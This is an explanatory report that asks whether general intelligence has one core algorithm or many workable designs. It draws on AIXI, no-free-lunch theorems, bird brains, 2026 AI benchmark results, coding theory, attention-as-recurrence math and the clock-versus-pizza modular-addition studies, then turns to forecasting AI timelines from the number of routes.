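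Minsky also believed that purely numerical neural networks were inherently bad at reasoning. He thought they couldn't parse sentences or handle nested structures, partly because they lacked adequate short-term memory. Transformers now do both with a uniform stack of layers. This is evidence against the idea that a mind needs many kinds of machinery from the start, but it may still need many kinds of procedure, which training can produce. For example, Baherwani and colleagues found attention patterns for copying in Pythia models, which are a specialized procedure inside a uniform network.

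A more abstract argument concerns the number of possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a map of possible minds on which all humans fit into one tiny dot, because they share a brain architecture. He writes that two AI systems could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. According to *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

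Yudkowsky made the argument to discourage sweeping claims about what every AI will do, and it works well for that. It provides very little evidence about how many designs are capable. If only one design in 2^999,999,900 had general intelligence, there would still be 2^100 such designs, or about 10^30. But they could all be trivial variations on one algorithm, with different memories or an extra layer.

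Yudkowsky has also called the old choice between logic and neural networks a false one. Bayesian networks, for example, represent how events depend on each other and update their estimates by the rules of probability, so they are neither logic-based systems nor neural networks. The failure of logic-based AI was therefore little evidence for neural networks in particular, since there were other approaches to try.

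Companies are now trying some of them. The news site Transformer describes three bets that differ from today's language models much more than a hybrid differs from a transformer:

- **World models.** Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn how actions lead to consequences. They would compress what they see and hear into an abstract summary and make predictions about that, instead of predicting each word or pixel.
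- **Pure reinforcement learning.** David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through trial and error without imitating human data.
- **Neurosymbolic AI.** Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million to combine language models with explicit symbolic reasoning, much as Minsky recommended.

Experienced researchers are betting on these other routes, but none has yet produced a system with the range of a leading language model. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, described current general-purpose world models as roughly equivalent to GPT-2.

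World models may not be a separate route, either. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later experiment, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but their internal map was full of impossible routes. So training on text-like data can produce a world model, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that the world model is accurate.

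Critics of Byrnes's forecast make the related point that even if language models fall short, a brain-like system is only one of many different designs that could replace them.

On a middle view, the space of possible minds is vast, but the designs people are likely to build fall within a narrow range of it. One reason is that it can take extra work to make a general learner bad at something. A program that learns to tell dogs from teapots can usually learn to tell cats from chickens, and preventing this would require a special cat detector. Developers also have an incentive to work on a system's weakest part, where improvements are often easiest, so different abilities tend to improve together.

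Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid fit this picture fairly well. One was better at copying and the other at tracking changes, but after the same initial training their scores were close in every broad area. However, similar scores were likely because both designs came from one laboratory and were trained on the same data. The range of abilities across designs might look much wider if developers had spent as much on designs that don't start from text.

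### Arguments from theory

Because computation is universal, some people doubt that there are radically different algorithms for intelligence. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can imitate any other if it has the right program. Any two universal systems can therefore perform the same computations, given enough time and memory.

But imitation can take many more steps. To check whether a string of n letters reads the same backward, a Turing machine with one tape needs a number of steps proportional to n², while a machine with two tapes needs a number proportional to n. For a million letters, that means trillions of steps instead of millions. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is also universal, but nobody plans to build AGI with it. Universality shows that a transformer could imitate a brain-like algorithm, or the reverse, but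 not how much computation that would take.

A different argument starts from the best possible predictor. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced it and giving shorter programs more weight. For a sequence x of zeros and ones, the total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. To predict the next digit, you compare the weight of x followed by 0 with the weight of x followed by 1.

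If the digits come from a random process that a computer can simulate, the expected squared errors in Solomonoff's probabilities have a finite sum, even over an endless sequence. That sum is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. With K = 1,000, the limit is about 347. One method therefore learns to predict every such process.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI turns this predictor into an agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, treat AIXI as a leading example of the belief that intelligence is one thing. They also discuss a related measure by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores an agent π by its average success across environments:

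Υ(π) = Σ w_μ · V_μ^π

Here V is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and w is the weight of that environment. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight.

No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. The method's results also depend on the choice of programming language, or reference machine, because that choice determines how long each program is. Switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be enormous. You could design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces some absurd sequence, which would then start with half of all the weight.

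A predictor recovers from a bad choice of reference machine as evidence comes in, though it may make many more mistakes first, but an agent may never recover. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some reference machines make AIXI assign such a high probability to disaster if it departs from a fixed routine that it never does. They concluded that the Legg-Hutter measure is subjective, because it also depends on the reference machine.

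Solomonoff's method therefore gives something like a single answer at David Marr's top level, which describes the problem to be solved. Real systems need approximations that can run on limited resources, and many different algorithms could provide them. Even the realist position that Oldenburg and colleagues describe allows different systems to be optimal under different resource limits.

People sometimes use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue the opposite, that no general learning algorithm can exist. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when you average over every possible world. For example, there are 256 ways to label the eight three-bit strings with a 0 or a 1. After a learner has seen five labels, eight possibilities remain for the other three. For each unseen string, four of these possibilities give a 0 and four give a 1, so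 any prediction is right half the time on average.

But this average gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of them are noise. Of all possible lists of labels of a given long length, fewer than one in 10^29 can be described in at least 100 fewer bits than the list itself takes up. Our world is full of patterns that allow much shorter descriptions, and a learner that looks for them can do well on many tasks. The theorems rule out a learner that is best in every possible world, but one learner could still be best, or close to it, in ours.

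They do explain why a good learner must have some built-in preferences. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the news site Transformer that humans may not be better at learning everything but "might be better at learning the things that are relevant in the human world". Preferences that help with learning those things might be little help in predicting how a protein folds.

### Birds and mammals

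Capable brains have evolved more than once, so they offer a test that AI can't yet provide. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived roughly 320 million years ago. Mammals have a six-layered cortex, while much of the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of clusters of cells without those layers. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and Clark's nutcrackers remember where they have hidden thousands of seeds.

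In February 2025 the journal *Science* published several studies of how bird and mammal brains develop. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, compared when and where neurons formed in chicks, geckos and mice, and which genes were active in them. Birds and mammals have circuits that process sensory information in similar ways, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions. The researchers concluded that the two groups probably evolved these circuits separately.

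Zaremba and colleagues found in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* that chickens share most types of inhibitory neurons (which quiet other neurons) with mammals and reptiles. But many of the chickens' excitatory neurons (which activate others) have diverged, though some still resemble cells in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

The bird results show that intelligent behavior doesn't require a six-layered cortex. They are less helpful for deciding whether it requires a particular algorithm. If evolution produced similar circuits twice, there may be only a few good ways to produce intelligent behavior, as believers in a single core would expect. The two lineages also weren't fully independent, since both started with the same kinds of neurons and probably the same basic ways of strengthening the connections between them. And birds haven't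 developed science, so the comparison covers only some of the abilities under debate.

### What the results of 2026 say about language models

Byrnes predicted in an essay that language models would never scale to superintelligence, even with reinforcement learning on tasks that have checkable answers. One test in the essay is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. The main reason for doubt is that language models get almost all their capabilities from imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge, but it isn't clear how they would get much further.

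In mathematics, at least one model has gone further. The essay mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a famous problem that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

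Claude found a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years, so learning from human text did not limit it to what people already knew. But one proof can't show how far language models can go beyond human knowledge in other fields.

Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to argue that a simple idea can take a long time to find, since many proofs look elegant only in hindsight. The proof has at least become much shorter, as a version posted five days later had 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

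Mathematics may be an unusually favorable case, because software can check a proof and reward the model for a correct one. A York University web page, *artificial intelligence*, argues that when language models rely on tools such as Lean, some of the intelligence comes from the people who designed those tools. That supports Minsky's preference for mixed systems. But Lean only checks the steps it is given, so a person or a model still has to find them.

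ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a model can figure out something unfamiliar, which Byrnes regards as the essence of AGI. It puts the model in small game-like environments where it must discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Developers had eight months to prepare for this kind of puzzle, so part of the gain may not carry over to other unfamiliar tasks.

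Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids like Google or a programming library. That doesn't fit Alpöge's account of the proof, in which Claude was ahead of the mathematician by the end.

None of this amounts to running a billion-dollar company alone, and machines still need far more experience than humans do. The news site Transformer contrasts the 50 supervised hours a learner needs for a Florida driver's license with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. The comparison leaves out the years the learner has already spent learning to see and move. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that brains use something current systems lack. In a 2026 interview, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

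The proof and the ARC-AGI-3 scores make it more likely that language models trained with reinforcement learning are enough for AGI, or nearly enough. We can't infer from them whether other designs would also be enough, because one design's success isn't evidence that others would fail.

### Why the two sides read the same evidence differently

Some of the disagreement is about what intelligence is, so more data may not resolve it. Oldenburg and colleagues describe a spectrum between two positions. Intelligence realists believe that one universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe intelligence is many different processes, each of which makes sense only in its own environment, so a single ranking is impossible or meaningless. Many researchers are in between. For instance, a person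 might believe in a universal process but test each ability separately because no good universal test exists.

The two positions lead to opposite readings of the same results:

| Evidence | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Performance improves smoothly with scale | Models are converging on a universal algorithm | Developers are getting better at their own benchmarks |
| A new ability appears suddenly | The model has made a real leap in reasoning | The test's pass mark makes gradual progress look sudden |
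| A model fails at something people find easy | It needs more training or a missing component | Its way of working is fundamentally different from ours |

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the first row with two papers. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft took GPT-4's success in many fields as a sign that it was an early, incomplete AGI. Melanie Mitchell had warned in 2021 against treating narrow successes as first steps toward general intelligence. She quoted the remark that this is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

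Realists can again explain the near-tie between transformers and modern recurrent models as different architectures approximating one algorithm, while pluralists can explain it as the result of engineers fitting several designs to the same tests.

Still, the positions lead to different expectations about failures. If a failure reflects a fundamental mismatch, more training of the same kind shouldn't remove it. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and November therefore favors the realist reading of the failures on that benchmark. A pluralist could reply that developers had only optimized for another benchmark, and testing that reply fairly would require tasks that nobody had prepared for.

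Examples from animals are harder to interpret. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have traveled. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and humans have different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist would reply that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the person comparing them.

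Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that helps a species survive counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest asking about more specific properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how efficient it is in its environment. This report's definition of capability is similarly specific, since it refers to stated tasks and resources. People set the problem for AI systems, so two systems asked to do a research scientist's job face the same problem, whether or not ants and humans do.

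## Does better understanding of a field reduce its designs to one?

Some people who think today's AI systems already have the core of general intelligence expect that, in hindsight, all successful designs will look like minor variants of the same design. They think AI development seems to offer a choice among many designs only until the results are known.

If better understanding generally reduces a field's designs to one, then researchers list many possible designs because they don't yet know what makes any of them work, and the list gets shorter as they learn. A forecaster's list of a dozen routes to advanced AI would then mostly reflect gaps in current knowledge.

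Hindsight alone can't confirm that only one design could have worked. Suppose you have ten keys and a locked door, and either only one key fits or all ten do. If you stop trying keys when the door opens, you'll know of exactly one that works in either case. To find out how many others would have worked, you have to try them or learn how the lock is built. AI companies also copy whatever succeeds, so later successes will probably resemble the first one even if very different designs would have done just as well.

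### Equivalence, dominance and lock-in

Many designs can become one for different reasons:

- **Equivalence.** Someone shows that apparently different designs are the same thing at some level of description.
- **Dominance.** One design proves better for the purpose at hand, and people drop the others.
- **Lock-in.** People keep using one design because their tools, skills and habits suit it, whether or not it is the best one.

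A field may settle on one design because it learns, usually from a proof or a measurement, that the designs are equivalent or that one dominates the others. It may also settle through lock-in, which can happen without the field learning anything more about the design it abandons. The claim about ignorance therefore holds only if equivalence or dominance is the usual reason fields settle on one design.

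The reason a field settled on one design also affects what would have happened if it had chosen another. If the two designs are equivalent, either would have worked. If one is dominant, the other might still have worked, but later or with more resources. If the field was locked in to one design, nobody knows how well the other would have worked.

### Computability: one definition, many languages

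The claim fits the theory of computation well. In the early 1930s, mathematicians had only an informal idea of what it means to calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined the calculable functions using systems of equations. Alonzo Church defined them using the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and calculating means substituting one expression into another. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

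These looked like three different theories, but within a few years Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions describe the same functions. The resulting thesis is commonly stated as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective" is an informal idea. But according to the Alignment Forum's *Church-Turing thesis*, people often take the agreement between Church's and Turing's definitions as evidence that both are right.

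Believers in a single core of intelligence hope for a similar result in AI, but the proofs of the 1930s unified only the definition of what is computable and left open how to compute it. The lambda calculus inspired Lisp and other functional programming languages, while languages such as C, in which programs are step-by-step instructions for changing memory, are closer to Turing's machine. Programmers still choose among hundreds of languages that can all compute the same functions, because they differ in speed and convenience. In David Marr's terms, the field settled a question at the top level while the number of designs one level down kept growing.

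### Error-correcting codes: a known limit and several ways to approach it

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. In a simple code, the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority value. If the channel flips 11% of bits at random, this code reduces the error rate to about 3.4% but triples the length of the message.

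In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how much better a code could do. Every noisy channel has a capacity, which is the highest rate at which information can get through with as few errors as you like. For a channel that flips each bit with probability p, the capacity is

C = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

message bits per transmitted bit. With p = 0.11, C is about 0.5. So a good enough code could make errors as rare as you like while only slightly more than doubling the length of the message, and no code could do it with less than double.

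Shannon proved that such codes exist but did not provide a practical one. *Channel Coding*, a history by Daniel Costello and David Forney, describes the next half century as a search for practical codes that come close to the limit. Algebraic codes dominated the first couple of decades. Another line of research, inspired more directly by Shannon's use of random codes, eventually succeeded.

Three families now come close to the limit:

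- **Turbo codes**, which Claude Berrou and colleagues introduced in 1993, encode the message twice, the second time with its bits shuffled. Two decoders then pass their guesses back and forth until they agree.
- **Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes** use a large number of checks, each covering only a few bits. Robert Gallager invented them in the early 1960s, and researchers mostly ignored them until the 1990s.
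- **Polar codes**, which Erdal Arıkan published in 2009, combine many uses of a channel so that some become almost perfect and the others almost useless. The message then goes over the good ones.

The survey *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) notes that turbo and LDPC codes can both be viewed as sparse codes on graphs, but that technical differences may still favor one or the other in a particular application. For example, the 4G mobile standard uses turbo codes for data, while 5G uses LDPC codes for data and polar codes for the much shorter control messages.

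This is good evidence against the claim that ambiguity about designs measures ignorance. Coding theorists know exactly how well the best possible code performs and can measure how far any other code falls short, yet several designs remain in use. One reason is that once a few designs are all close to that limit, none can perform much better than the others, so engineers choose based on factors such as delay, chip area and message length.

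### Landing gear: a winner that engineers couldn't see in advance

Almost every fast airplane today folds its wheels away in flight, a choice that now seems obvious. *The Retractable Airplane Landing Gear and the Northrop "Anomaly"* (1994), by the aeronautical engineer and historian of technology Walter Vincenti, examines whether it was obvious in the early 1930s. Other American designers were then starting to use retractable gear, but Jack Northrop kept building advanced airplanes with fixed wheels inside streamlined covers called trousers.

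Vincenti found that the better choice wasn't evident to competent engineers, although Northrop looks stubborn in hindsight. Retractable gear reduced drag but added weight and complexity, and the mechanism could fail. Trousers removed part of the drag with far less machinery. Engineers had to build and fly both kinds to find out which was better.

Whether retractable gear was worth its weight also depended on speed. The power needed to push an exposed wheel through the air grows with the cube of speed, so it is about 4.6 times as high at 250 miles per hour as at 150, while the weight of the retraction mechanism stays the same. As better engines and airframes made planes faster, retractable gear became the better choice for more of them, and by 1936 Northrop's company was using it too, on its A-17A attack plane.

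This is a case of dominance, and it fits the claim in one way, because designers of fast airplanes went from two serious options to one. But the engineers of 1930 couldn't know how fast airplanes would soon be flying, and that mattered more than any ignorance about landing gear. Fixed gear also worked well enough to fly, and it never disappeared. Many small airplanes, such as the Cessna 172, still use it because at their speeds the savings in weight and cost are worth more than the drag.

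The replacement of LSTMs by transformers also looks like dominance, since the gap in training computation grew with scale. Transformers and newer recurrent models, however, are partly equivalent.

### How attention can become a recurrence

At each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers. The key k and the value v serve as address and content, as in Gated DeltaNet, and the query q describes what the current token is looking for. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layer's output at position t is

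y_t = Σ w_i v_i, where w_i = exp(k_i · q_t) / Σ exp(k_j · q_t),

and both sums run over all positions up to t. The product k_i · q_t is large when the key matches the query, so the output is an average of the stored values in which the best matches count most. The layer has to keep every key and value, because it can't know what later queries will look for.

In 2020 Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues studied a simpler version, linear attention. In the form researchers mostly use now, it drops the exponential and the division:

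y_t = Σ v_i (k_i · q_t)

The same q_t appears in every term, so you can move it outside the sum:

y_t = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

Here v_i k_iᵀ is a table of numbers made by multiplying every entry of v_i by every entry of k_i. The sum in brackets no longer depends on the query. If we call it M_t, the layer can update it one token at a time:

M_t = M_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ
y_t = M_t q_t

This is a recurrent model with a fixed-size memory, because the size of M depends on the length of the key and value vectors, not the length of the text. Both ways of computing the layer give exactly the same output, so it makes no sense to ask whether linear attention is "really" attention or "really" recurrent.

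Many newer recurrent models multiply M_{t−1} by a fading factor, like Gated DeltaNet's α, before adding the new content. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) points out that fixing this factor at 1 in Mamba-2, a state-space model, gives linear attention.

In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) showed that a large family of state-space models can be computed in two ways, step by step or all at once with a grid that compares every pair of positions, as in attention. They also proved that, within a broad class of attention methods, any that has a fast recurrent form must be a state-space model. By combining the two ways of computing these models, they made the core layer of Mamba-2 two to eight times faster than Mamba's, with room for a memory at least eight times larger.

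But this equivalence doesn't cover ordinary transformers, as Dao and Gu acknowledge in a footnote about their title. Ordinary transformers apply an exponential to k · q. The exponential expands into the infinite series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 and so on, and each further power of k · q needs a larger table, so an exact recurrent version would need an infinitely large memory. This fits the experiments in which purely recurrent models did worse than transformers at recalling items from long lists.

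### One learning problem behind many layers

In *Test-time regression*, Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) offer a broader unification that includes ordinary attention. They treat a layer's memory as a function m that should return the right value for each key. Finding such a function is a regression problem, or fitting a curve to data, and the layer solves it again for every new text it reads. It tries to minimize

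½ Σ γ_i ‖v_i − m(k_i)‖²,

where γ_i says how much each stored pair matters. A designer chooses these weights, the kind of function m may be, and the method for minimizing the error. Each combination gives a different layer.

A small example shows how layers differ. Suppose the text contains two pairs, the first with key (1, 0) and value 3, and the second with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. The keys overlap, so storing one pair can disturb the other.

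Linear attention adds the pairs, so its memory is 3 · (1, 0) + 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4), and a query that matches the first key returns 6 instead of 3. DeltaNet, the basis of the Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid, first computes what its memory returns for the second key, 1.8, and then stores only the missing 3.2. Its memory becomes (4.92, 2.56). The regression problem has an exact solution, (3, 4), which returns both values correctly.

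| Layer | How it solves the problem | First value (should be 3) | Second value (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Adds every pair, ignoring overlap between keys | 6 | 6.8 |
| DeltaNet | Corrects its error on each new pair | 4.92 | 5 |
| Exact linear regression | Finds the best fit to all pairs | 3 | 5 |
| Ordinary attention | Keeps every pair and averages the values | 3.8 | 4.2 |

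Ordinary attention gets closer if training makes the keys and queries longer, because this sharpens the average. If both are three times as long, it returns about 3.05 and 4.95. Exact linear regression makes no error here, but its memory is also fixed in size, so it can't fit an unlimited number of pairs. It also takes a lot of computation, because it inverts a matrix at every step. Wang and colleagues describe linear attention as a crude approximation that avoids the inversion by treating the keys as if they didn't overlap.

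Researchers at Google soon proposed another unification, called Miras, in *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). Miras describes a layer by four choices: the structure of its memory, the memory's objective, how the memory retains old content, and the algorithm that updates it. The researchers fit 16 earlier models into this scheme, including the transformer, Mamba and Gated DeltaNet. They also object that the regression view has to simplify some recurrent models, so it covers them only approximately.

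Almost all the earlier models used one of two objectives, so Behrouz and colleagues tried others. One of their three new models, Yaad, limits how much a single surprising item can change its memory. They report that the new models outperformed transformers and other recurrent models in tests of language modeling, common-sense reasoning and recall.

The field now has several overlapping general descriptions of its layers, and each has made it easier to invent new layers. Fichtl and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers put popular architectures into a single mathematical family and used an evolutionary algorithm to search it for new designs. The search found designs that outperformed highly tuned transformers and hybrids, and one of them, slightly modified, became Liquid AI's LFM2, a model for phones and other small devices.

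### Clock and pizza

Two networks can also seem to learn different procedures until someone finds a better description of both. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined small transformers trained on this task and described a procedure later called the clock. The network places each number on a circle and adds the two angles, which requires multiplication, and attention can provide that.

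In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that very similar networks used another procedure. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant. Those with fixed attention seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

A 12-hour clock shows why averaging works. The midpoint between 11 and 2 lies toward 12:30, as does the midpoint between 10 and 3. The midpoint between 4 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, toward 6:30. These pairs all add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the center. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which "slice of pizza" the midpoint is in. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the center.

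Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that the two networks used different procedures. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so a small change to either should affect the output in the same way. The two effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the ordinary one. When they kept only one of the circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one procedure to the other. They concluded that even simple problems can have surprisingly diverse solutions.

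Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) described both procedures as versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 11. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks responds to waves of one frequency and narrows the answer to a set of candidates. Together, several groups with different frequencies leave only the right answer. Unlike the theorem, this method also works when the modulus is a prime number such as 59, because the sets only have to be approximate.

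From this description, McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus n. According to their theorem, five random frequencies are enough at n = 59 to give the right answer a lead of a tenth of the maximum score with 90% probability, and nine are enough at n = 5,900. They trained clock, pizza and simpler networks on a wide range of moduli, and the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically. The one known exception was a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of its inputs, which learns about n/2 frequencies.

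Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock procedure doesn't arise naturally. They downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and looked at whole groups of neurons together. In both networks, the first layer after attention arranged the inputs as a flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks.

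A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side produced a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. This shape is still related to the others, since the disc is a flattened projection of the torus. Zhong and colleagues did measure real differences in the networks' outputs, but the newer work explains them as variations within one method.

Modular addition may be unusually likely to produce this kind of convergence. Numbers can be added in any order and grouped in any way, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that a network which has learned these two rules well enough must arrange the numbers along a closed loop. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that many independent studies found such circles, although a general theory of classifiers predicts that 59 possible answers would spread across 58 dimensions instead of two. So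 the networks probably converge because the task allows few good solutions. A research scientist's job has no known symmetry this simple, and it may allow many more.

### When does a common description explain anything?

You can unify any set of designs by describing them vaguely enough. For example, every language model is a function from text to probabilities, and every airplane is a machine that pushes air. Critics could reasonably say that "regression" and "one core algorithm" are also too vague to explain anything.

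A useful test of a description is whether it predicts which variant will perform better, preferably before anyone has measured their performance. Turing's universality fails this test because it doesn't distinguish a fast program from a hopelessly slow one. Shannon's theory passes easily because it can be used to calculate how much any code could still improve. The account of modular addition also passes. It correctly predicted how many frequencies networks would use, and it implies that networks with too few will separate right answers from wrong ones less clearly.

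The regression view of sequence models has a mixed record. It explains why linear attention is bad at recall and why letting old content fade helps, but engineers already knew both, and the LSTM had a way to forget decades earlier. Experiments by Merrill and colleagues comparing recurrent layers were a better test. As the regression view would suggest, at the largest size they compared, Gated DeltaNet, which corrects its errors, did better than Mamba-2, which only adds new content and lets old content fade.

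However, the same view would not have led researchers to the sign reversal that helps recurrent layers like Olmo Hybrid's track changes. Erasing the old content under a key already makes room to fit the new value exactly, so reversing the content's sign overshoots. The reversal helps only because the layer is doing something other than recall. A description can therefore cover every layer in use and still leave out an ability that only some of them have.

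Miras has a similar weakness. Behrouz and colleagues found that different design choices gave their models different strengths, so the scheme lists possible designs but doesn't rank them.

Nobody has a description of general intelligence that passes the test. Solomonoff's method defines an ideal predictor, but a company can't use it to predict whether a transformer or a hybrid will get closer to that ideal with a given budget. Until some theory makes that prediction possible, the claim that all successful designs are "really" one is mostly a decision about how to describe them. It may well be a good decision, but a forecaster still needs to know whether a second design would have worked if the first had failed.

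### Rejecting one design doesn't specify another

People can also overcount designs by treating the absence of a feature as a design. In *Selling Nonapples* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a wagon builder whose wooden wagons keep catching fire and who announces a new era of wagons made from "nonwood". This barely narrows the choice of material, because there are far more materials that aren't wood than kinds of wood. The builder still has to choose a specific material, such as iron.

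Yudkowsky's real target was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built robots from many small modules that react to their surroundings, without a central model of the world or central planning. Yudkowsky argued that Brooks had mostly removed things, so programmers had to put order back by hand. Sebastian Thrun, a critic of Brooks's approach, instead added a specific tool, a programming language with built-in support for probabilities and learning. He used it to write the software for a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines and trained the robot in less than two hours. He said comparable systems usually needed at least a hundred times as much code. Thrun's team also won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 212-kilometer desert race for driverless cars.

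The general point still holds, but the example is a little unfair to Brooks. The essay mentions that the Roomba, a very successful robot vacuum cleaner, apparently used this architecture, and one reader commented that the best robot-soccer teams had used it too. An approach that produces working robots must include more than instructions on what to leave out.

In AI, "not a transformer" covers LSTMs, Gated DeltaNet, logic-based systems and an enormous number of programs that do nothing useful. We would therefore learn very little from evidence that transformers will hit a limit about what would replace them, or whether any replacement is close. Yann LeCun's plan for world models is specific enough to count as a route because engineers can build it and see whether it works. "Something other than language models" is too vague to count, and a forecaster who lists it as a route has to estimate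 its chances without knowing what it is.

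## How does the number of workable routes change estimates of when advanced AI arrives?

Counting more routes to advanced AI raises the estimated chance of an early arrival, but how much depends on what the routes have in common. If ten routes all need the same missing idea or the same unaffordable chips, an early arrival is hardly more likely with ten routes than with one.

A disjunctive forecast assumes advanced AI will arrive if any one of several routes succeeds, while a conjunctive forecast assumes it will arrive only if every one of several steps succeeds. Forecasters can often describe the same event either way and get very different estimates.

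### Many paths or many steps

The essayist Gwern Branwen defends disjunctive forecasts in *Technology Forecasting*, arguing that pessimists fix on one scenario for how a technology would have to work, find a weak step in it, and conclude that the technology will fail. Even if they are right about that design, engineers can replace the weak step, work around it or choose another design, so the technology fails only if every path fails. A critic of the Wright brothers could have been right that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but would have been wrong to conclude that people would never fly.

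Having several ways to do each step can greatly raise the estimated chance that a technology succeeds. If a technology needs four steps and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 6%. If engineers have three independent ways to do each step, each with a 50% chance, that rises to about 59%.

Branwen uses the same reasoning to predict which of two proposed ways to produce human genomes optimized for many traits will come first. Iterated embryo selection depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and probably only one procedure would do that. Genome synthesis can use any of several methods for joining the building blocks of DNA, so researchers who get stuck on one can switch to another. Branwen therefore bets that synthesis will come first, even though embryo selection has a considerable head start.

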